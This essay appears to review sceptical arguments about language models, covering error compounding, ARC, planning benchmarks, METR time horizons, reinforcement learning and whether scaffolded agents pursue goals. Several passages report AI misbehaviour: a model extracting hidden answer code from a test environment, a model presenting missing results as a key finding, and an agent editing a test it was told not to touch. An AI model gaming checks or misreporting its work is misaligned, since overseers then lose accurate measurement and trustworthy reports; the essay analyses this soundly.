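A different reply gives the credit to the machinery around the model. On this view, the model produces a large number of guesses, most of them bad, and something else picks out the good ones. Kambhampati recommended this arrangement for planning problems, and it describes much of the 2026 work. About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). (Lean is a language for writing such proofs.)

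A checker can only find a right answer among the guesses it receives. If the guesses are independent and each is right with probability p, it takes 1/p guesses on average to get a right one, or about eleven when p is 9%. Finding one particular sequence of twenty tokens at random would take about 10⁹⁴ guesses, more than any computer will ever make. So the model must be contributing a great deal, even if most of its guesses are wrong.

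The checking was not always automatic, either. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that anybody can check a full attack, such as the one on HAWK, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A result that only speeds up an impractical attack, as with AES, is much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an AES attack that the model had found in a week.

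This reply is right that a model that is usually wrong will mostly waste its users' time when nobody can easily tell its good answers from its bad ones. But this limit protects computer systems less than it might appear to, because the results that are hard to check are often the ones that don't work in practice yet. If an attack does work, an attacker can find that out by running it, without needing a proof. Epoch AI's researchers suggest that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can confirm that a suspected flaw is real by building the exploit itself.

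### Slow experiments

The last reply is that none of this carries over to biology. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* itself notes that a program can test a proposed attack on a code immediately, with an indisputable result, whereas laboratory experiments are slow and often ambiguous.

Suppose a model's suggestions work 5% of the time in both fields, so success takes about twenty attempts on average. That is twenty minutes if each test takes a minute, but about five months if each takes a week and has to wait for the one before. The biologist also has to pay for materials, may misread the result, and may not know whether the idea or the technique was at fault. Hong and colleagues allowed participants unlimited attempts for eight weeks, and about 94% still didn't finish the central tasks.

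This is the reply that still supports some reassurance. Successes in mathematics and code-breaking are poor evidence that a model will soon discover new biological hazards, and anyone who extrapolates from one to the other should explain how the necessary experiments will be done. But the reassurance comes from biology and depends very little on the stochastic-parrot view. A human scientist would also have to wait for cells to grow, so the reply would be just as good if language models understood everything they wrote.

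It also covers only discovery. An attacker who relies on established knowledge doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it, and may need only to assemble the facts and overcome the practical difficulties. The relevant evidence on whether models help with this is the laboratory trial, which found a weak, uncertain benefit, and the work of Zhang and colleagues, who found a much larger benefit on written tasks.

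The trial's result could go out of date. Hong and colleagues mention newer models built for biology, which make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and tools that automate laboratory work. They caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were novices, who often can't recognise a wrong answer. A trained biologist can discard the bad suggestions and use the rest, so a fallible model may be most helpful to the people most able to do harm.

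## Predicted limits on capability and what happened to them

Sceptics have often publicly predicted that language models would never do certain things, and some named a test for their predictions. Some predictions are based on mathematical arguments about any system that writes one token at a time. Others are based on the failures of particular models, which sceptics expected later models to repeat.

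### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun put forward the best-known mathematical argument in talks he gave in 2023. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that nothing later in the answer can repair them. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e = 0.01 and n = 1,000 (about 750 words of English), the chance is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that models of this kind were doomed without a major redesign.

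The arithmetic is right, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that nothing can repair an error. If the model or a checking program catches and fixes 99% of the errors, e falls to 0.0001 and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 90%.

A defender of LeCun can point out that this only postpones the trouble, since at 100,000 tokens the chance is back below 0.01%. But that assumes that an error which escapes the check stays uncaught forever. Suppose instead that a model on course goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that a model off course gets back with probability r. In the long run it is on course for a proportion

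r / (r + e)

of the time, however long the job is. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that comes to 91%. Programmers work roughly like this, because they make mistakes all day and find most of them when they run the code.

Some mistakes are impossible to undo, and a check catches only the kinds of error it was designed to detect. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, warns that errors in agents accumulate unnoticed until something breaks. In one of his examples, a town uses AI-written code to schedule rubbish collection and later finds that the program has been sending requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. The code runs without an error message, so an agent that checks only whether code runs would miss the problem. For tasks like this, r is close to zero and LeCun's formula is a fair description.

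### What one pass through the network can compute

Other limits are backed by proofs. A transformer sends text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A task whose many steps must be done in order can therefore need more layers than the transformer has.

Suppose someone lines up five different cups, repeatedly swaps any two of them, and then asks where each cup ended up. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can answer this in one pass for sequences of every length. Making the layers wider doesn't help.

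The limit is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 swaps, and large models have many more than ten layers. That doesn't show training would lead a model to use this method.

Writing out the steps gets around the limit much more simply. The model writes the order of the cups after the first swap, reads what it wrote, applies the second swap, and continues, so each pass through the network handles only one swap. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers which write intermediate steps can solve everything that single-pass transformers can, and more. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that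 an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so a real model may still fail. But a sceptic who cites a proof about what transformers can't compute needs to check whether it covers models that write out their steps.

Kempt and Lavie also discuss two broader arguments from 2024. Felin and Holweg argue that people reason from theories about causes, which let them expect things their data don't yet support, while a language model has only the data. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that building human-level cognition by machine learning is infeasible because it would require impossible computing resources. Kempt and Lavie reply mainly by citing reasoning models, which already correct their own work. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected more directly that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the behaviour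 a machine has to learn. Learning an arbitrary pattern of behaviour may well be infeasible, but human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit.

### Marcus's wall

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, Gary Marcus argued that making neural networks bigger wouldn't produce genuine comprehension, and that researchers should combine them with older symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts. He gave no date or score that could test his claim about comprehension, so when much more capable models appeared within a year, he could still say that they didn't comprehend anything.

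He was more specific two months later, when he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 on what AI would be able to do by 2029. Marcus listed five tasks:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check

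Musk would have won the bet if AI managed three of the tasks, but he never took it. The proof-checking task looks nearly done, given how many of OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts came with computer-checked proofs, but AI is still a long way from managing the cooking task.

In November 2024, when news outlets reported that bigger models were bringing smaller gains, Marcus announced that his prediction had come true. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which can run code while they work on a problem, had vindicated his call for hybrids. These replies are consistent, but they make the "wall" a limit on only one method of building AI. If engineers can get past that limit by adding a code interpreter, it does little to help predict what AI systems will be able to do in five years.

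### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group released a proper test, PlanBench, in 2022. Its best-known part is Blocks World, including the disguised version that GPT-4 did badly on. By September 2024, the best ordinary language model they tried, a version of Llama, solved 62.6% of the standard problems and under 5% of the disguised ones.

OpenAI released o1-preview that month, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it at once in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) (LRM means "large reasoning model"). The model solved 97.8% of the standard problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and only about 24% of bigger problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. It also often produced plans for unsolvable problems. Conventional planning software solved every solvable problem at a tiny fraction of the cost.

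Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated the exercise a year later in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, with harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a respected planning program. Disguising the names still lowered every language model's score, though by less than in earlier studies.

Kambhampati's prediction was right about the models he tested, and the effect of disguised names has been surprisingly persistent. His joke about stopping a rogue GPT-4 with a simple planning problem was out of date after about six months. When o1 came out, he put it in a new category, calling it an approximate reasoner and the older models approximate retrievers. He guessed that OpenAI had added something like the search procedure of a Go program.

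### Chollet's grids

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. He also introduced ARC, a set of puzzles designed so that stored knowledge would not help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every enclosed shape", and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers is useless.

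For five years, ARC was the sceptics' best evidence. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. That June, Chollet called language models an "off-ramp" from the road to general intelligence. In December, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, but denied that o3 was a general intelligence. He said it might score under 30% on a new version of the test that would still be easy for people.

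That forecast was correct. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that the version of o3 OpenAI released scored 3% on the new puzzles. A third version of the benchmark followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must experiment to find out what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%.

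| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports the November figures from ARC Prize. The previous model had already come close. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

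The software company MindStudio explains that GPT-6 Astra's set-up had an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. It considers this fair if the finished product works the same way, but objects that OpenAI's chart compared the result with older models that had no adapter. That is a good reason not to treat 99.9% as the size of the improvement. But the thirty-point gap between the two set-ups of GPT-6.2 Astra matters for assessing risk, because it suggests that a standard test can badly understate what a model will do for a developer who adjusts the software around it.

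Sceptics can also say that once a format is public, developers can generate any number of practice puzzles, so a high score shows less about unfamiliar tasks than Chollet had hoped. MindStudio notes that ARC Prize itself doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived once people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that standard, the relevant measure is how long each new test lasts. The first ARC lasted five years, the second at most twenty months, and the third about eight.

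### Apple's towers

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which got more attention than any other sceptical paper of that year. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one notch at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution takes

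2ᴺ − 1

moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Supplying the method for solving the tower made hardly any difference.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits an AI model as co-author. A tower of 15 discs needs 32,767 moves, and listing them all would have exceeded the models' output limits. Some of the outputs had given this as the reason for stopping. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models had scored zero on them. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, the models wrote one.

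Marcus, who had promoted the Apple paper, answered that models also failed at the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, which needs only 255 moves, well within their output limits. A replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models still had trouble at around eight discs when output limits were not a factor, but they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs of travellers when the puzzles had solutions.

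Meyerson and colleagues then used the same puzzle to show how much depends on the system around the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), they took a tower of 20 discs, which needs 1,048,575 moves, and gave each move to a fresh copy of a small, cheap model. Several copies voted on every move, and the software accepted a move once it was three votes ahead. If each vote is independently wrong with probability q, the chance that the wrong move wins is at most about

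(q / (1 − q))³

With q = 0.002, a single model working alone should make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle, and voting reduces the expected number to less than 0.01. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

This adds a repair step to LeCun's formula. The repair is only repetition, but it needs independent errors, because copies that share a misconception will vote for the same wrong move. The researchers had also split up the task and supplied the strategy, which is the hard part of most real work.

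### Whether these are still language models

When the results changed, Marcus, Kambhampati and Chollet each said that the successful systems were different from the language models they had made claims about. Marcus called them hybrids, Kambhampati called them reasoners, and Chollet suspected that o3 was searching through possible programs written in ordinary language. Kempt and Lavie, who have no prediction to defend, also treat reasoning models as a separate kind of system.

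There is a good case that the success of a system with added components doesn't refute a prediction about the limits of language models alone. Marcus called for hybrid systems in 2022, and Kambhampati recommended combining a language model with a checker before o1 existed.

An OpenAI researcher described o3 as just a language model with reinforcement learning. Outsiders could confirm that this was enough to build a reasoning model in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its model R1. DeepSeek started with an ordinary pretrained model and rewarded correct answers. It also tried the kind of tree search that Go programs use, but reported that it couldn't make the search work well. R1 writes one token after another like any other transformer, so the guess that reasoning models must contain a separate search procedure was wrong, at least for R1.

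Even where the reply is correct, the sceptic still has no forecast about any leading product. A sceptic could make one by saying which further additions a product would need to gain the next ability and how hard they would be to build. Chollet came closest to this, because he kept building new tests.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A better-defined version of the argument is that perhaps the pretrained model could already solve the problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning only makes it do so more often. If so, the limits sceptics predicted for pretrained models would also apply to reasoning models.

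Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt. When Yue and colleagues allowed dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them.

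Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of attempts, while the trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 70%. With 256 attempts, the base model's score rises to 99.4%, while the trained model's stays at 70%. Training has made the model far more reliable but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already do the reasoning seen in the trained models. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, could add new reasoning.

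One difficulty is that a model given many attempts may reach the right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the competition problems researchers often use, guessing will hit it within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions for most of them. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model however many attempts they allowed.

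Other researchers thought the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the base model had failed on every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues had more control over what the model knew because they taught it made-up operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained two operations together, and the model went on to solve longer chains that it had never practised. Training on worked examples of the same problems instead didn't have this effect.

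These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A short course of reinforcement learning on one kind of problem mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Longer or better-designed training can teach a model to combine skills it already has into new ones. Pretraining still plays an important role, which is roughly what someone who holds the interpolation claim should expect.

This limit doesn't reduce the danger much, because drawing out an ability a model already has is enough to change what it can do on a long task. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 60% of attempts. And if Yue and colleagues are right, a pretrained model already has abilities that don't show up in a single attempt, so publishing its weights also releases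 those abilities.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model try them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

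P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs, since models usually finish much faster than people. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks near that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

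*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. LeCun's argument held both fixed. In his formula, the length at which success falls to 50% is about 0.69/e, where e is the rate of uncorrected errors, so the horizon can double only if e halves.

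METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold a year. The length rose from 110 minutes to 40 hours, about 22-fold, in roughly a year and a half. Anyone who relied on error compounding in 2023 to rule out week-long tasks would have been wrong.

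The exact figures are less reliable than the trend. The report on the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the earlier set of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, complains that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025. It adds that the topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar work, even by accident.

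Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

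A newer problem is that models cheat on the tests. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs. This evidence is awkward for a sceptic because it makes the horizon less certain but also shows a model finding a way round its restrictions.

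### From tidy tasks to messy ones

The most important doubt is whether the trend applies outside software. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. METR puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, which suggests that Marcus's kitchen was a good choice of test.

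METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, and a program can score the results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the extrapolated level only about 18 months late. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation. If that continues, a forecast based on METR's chart will be wrong by more each year.

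Results on the tasks that METR added in November support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

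Models are better at coding than at choosing research directions, probably because developers can reward a model for code that runs, but nobody can quickly tell whether a research direction was a good choice. Sceptics can therefore predict that models will do worse at tasks developers can't reliably score. This prediction is more promising than their old ones because it is based on how developers train models and identifies where the failures should be. It would look doubtful if models became as good at choosing research directions as they are at coding while developers still had no reliable way to score the choice.

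### Familiar puzzles and misleading workings

Sceptics also have two older kinds of evidence. One is that models fail on altered versions of familiar problems, as with the kilogram of feathers. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The cipher works the same way in both cases, so this looks very much like a text predictor guessing. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, the effect was smaller but still there.

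This evidence goes out of date quickly. Ethan Mollick, a professor who tries out new models as they appear, thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind, but he writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that these gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and have become harder to describe. A list of trick questions is therefore a poor guide to where such a model will fail.

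The other evidence concerns the steps that reasoning models write out. Millière and Buckner report that the validity of these steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. They trained some on correct records of a search procedure and others on records that belonged to different mazes. The models trained on the wrong records did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar mazes.

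So the steps may help a model for reasons that have little to do with their content. Each extra token adds another pass through the network, and so more computation, whatever the token is. This weakens Kempt and Lavie's description of reasoning models as thinking out loud, but it doesn't lower any of the scores. A model that reaches right answers by a process nobody can read is also harder to supervise than one whose written steps show how it reached them. The maze results came from small models built for the purpose, so they show that the content of the steps can be irrelevant, but not how often it is in a commercial product.

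### Epoch's attempt to replace its own staff

The strongest current evidence for the sceptics comes from ordinary office work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output against the requirements it would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean the task was ready to automate (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

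The next round, in November, tested different models and reached the same verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Because the index doesn't reflect this gap, it is a weak basis for predicting what either model will do in an office or when used by a criminal. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, much as the interpolation claim would suggest. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

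The result is less reassuring than the headline suggests, because two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, and because Epoch drops tasks from the test once models can do them. It had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that loses its easiest tasks this way will keep showing failure for some time, even while models take over more of the work.

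One failure from October is more informative than the averages. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. No program crashed and no test failed, so nothing prompted it to check again. LeCun's argument still holds in this situation, because the model's chance of correcting an error depends on getting some sign that it has made one.

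## Whether agents built from text predictors pursue goals

Many of the outcomes that AI safety researchers fear most involve a system that pursues a goal against the wishes of the people in charge of it, but an agent might be able to do a week's work without having any goals. Some people dismiss these fears by arguing that developers train a language model to predict text, so its only goal, if it has one, is accurate prediction. In a stricter version of the argument, the model has no goals because it only computes probabilities. In either case, it would have no reason to deceive anyone or avoid shutdown.

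The argument is partly right about pretraining. The documents a model trains on are already written, so it can reduce its error only by predicting the text better, not by changing what comes next. Pretraining therefore doesn't reward a model for steering people towards writing more predictable text, so there is little reason to expect a base model to do it. Reinforcement learning is different because the reward depends on the effects of the model's text, such as whether the code it writes runs.

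The argument also conflates the training objective, the model's behaviour and the behaviour of the loop the model runs in. The objective is the quantity that developers adjust the weights to improve. The model's behaviour is the text it produces in response to other text. The loop's behaviour is what happens when software carries out the commands in that text and sends the results back to the model.

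An old-fashioned thermostat shows why the loop needs to be considered separately from its parts. A metal strip bends as the temperature changes and turns on the heater when the room gets cold. Neither the strip nor the heater can regulate the temperature alone, but together they bring the room back to 20 degrees whenever someone opens a window. Similarly, Lin points out that a language model in a loop with tools can work as a controller that makes decisions, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. In one of Lin's examples, a model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

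### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a calendar program that fails one of its tests, and tells it not to change the tests.

1. The scaffolding puts the request into a text, along with a list of commands the agent can use, and passes it to the model.
2. The model's continuation includes a command to run the tests. The software runs them and adds the result, which is that the program gave 1 March 2024 where the test expected 29 February.
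3. The model now predicts a command to open the file that handles dates, and the software adds the file's contents to the text.
4. The model writes a change that makes every fourth year a leap year. The software applies it and runs the tests again. The original test passes, but a test for the year 1900 fails.
5. With the new failure in the text, the model writes an exception for century years that don't divide by 400. Every test passes, and the model writes a message to tell the user that it has finished.

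The goal is stored as a sentence in the text. The weights store a more general tendency to carry out requests, which comes mostly from post-training. If the user had asked the agent to delete the calendar, the agent would have worked towards deleting it with the same weights. Feedback also corrects errors through the text, because a failed test changes the text, which changes the prediction, while the weights stay the same throughout.

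An agent can therefore lose its goal if the goal drops out of the text. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software often replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out the ban on changing the tests, the agent may edit the failing test instead of fixing the program. A goal can also outlast the session. If the agent saves its plan in a file, a different model can read the file next week and carry on.

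A sceptic can fairly say that the goal in this example belongs to the user, but that is reassuring only if the goal and the agent's steps towards it are both harmless. Here the agent's steps made the 1900 test fail for a few seconds, which the user never asked for.

### Thermostats, chess tables and four accounts of goals

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what a system needs in order to have a goal. A useful test case is the chess endgame table, which lists every position with only a few pieces and records whether each is won, lost or drawn.

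To build a chess endgame table, a program starts with every checkmate and works backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to mark. During play, the software doesn't need to search. It looks up the positions that its legal moves lead to and picks a winning one. Existing tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, including some wins that take more than 500 moves. The storage claim is literally true of these tables, as it is of Blockhead. But people have built these tables, and nobody can save a lost game against them.

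The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. It adds little for the thermostat, because "the switch closes below 20 degrees" is just as short as "it wants the room at 20 degrees". The description of the switch also predicts what will happen if someone holds a match to the metal strip. The stance is very useful for the endgame table, because reading all the entries would take many lifetimes, but anyone can predict that the table will win from a won position.

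On Patrick Butlin's account, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, an agent must be able to learn which actions will help it reach a goal several steps later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to "instrumental value". The program that built the endgame table worked out which moves lead to checkmate, but the finished table learns nothing. Millière and Buckner think many language-model agents arguably qualify, because they change their behaviour in response to feedback. Butlin sets a higher standard for desires, which require a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents do not meet this standard, because their designers specify their goals.

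Leonard Dung treats agency as several qualities that a system can have to different degrees. According to Millière and Buckner, he rates language models low on autonomy, because they need prompts, and on efficacy, because they don't act on the physical world directly. He credits them with some goal-directedness. These low ratings depend more on how people use a model than on the model itself. A developer can raise its efficacy by giving it a bank account, and its autonomy by having a timer send it a prompt every morning.

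MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They compare two ways of predicting a system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a particular goal with some level of skill, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is

average of ln P(action | goal) − ln(1/n)

where P(action | goal) is the probability that the best-fitting goal-based prediction gave to the action the system took. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

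0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese and a thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off each score 0.69. An endgame table scores ln 20, or about 3.0, in a position where only one of 20 legal moves wins. If five of the 20 moves win, the score drops to ln 4, or about 1.4, because a winning move is weaker evidence of aiming at a win when more of the available moves win.

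| Account | Thermostat | Endgame table | Scaffolded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | A goal adds little to a description of the switch | A goal is by far the easiest way to predict the result | A goal is useful for as long as the agent keeps to it |
| Butlin | Not an agent, since it can't learn | Not an agent, since its entries never change | Arguably an agent |
| Dung | Works unprompted but controls one thing | Very good at winning, with no influence outside the game | Depends on its tools and how much it does unprompted |
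| MacDermott and colleagues | Up to 0.69 per choice | About 3.0 when one move in 20 wins | Depends on which outcome one measures |

MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that behaves consistently gets the top score for goal-directedness if its supposed goal is to do exactly what it does. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. Once a model is in use, there is no finished document to check its predictions against, so saying that it aims only to produce the next token is like saying that a rock aims only to fall. To learn about an agent, one has to measure an outcome outside the text, such as whether the calendar works. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be infeasible for complicated systems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a simpler measure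 based on whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many goals that reward only a few outcomes. They tested it in toy environments.

Butlin wouldn't call the endgame table an agent, but that makes no difference to someone playing against it. His account does help to predict what would happen if someone changed the rules. If pawns could no longer become queens, the table would keep giving the same moves and fail to win games it could have won, while a system that could learn from the results would adjust. Risk assessors need to know how well an agent still reaches an outcome when circumstances change, and researchers can test this.

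### Blocks and keys

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimated R* by testing each of the necessary skills separately. If random towers of blocks averaged 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give a model 19 cm, and it actually managed 18 cm, it would score 0.75. A weak model that does its best can score 1.

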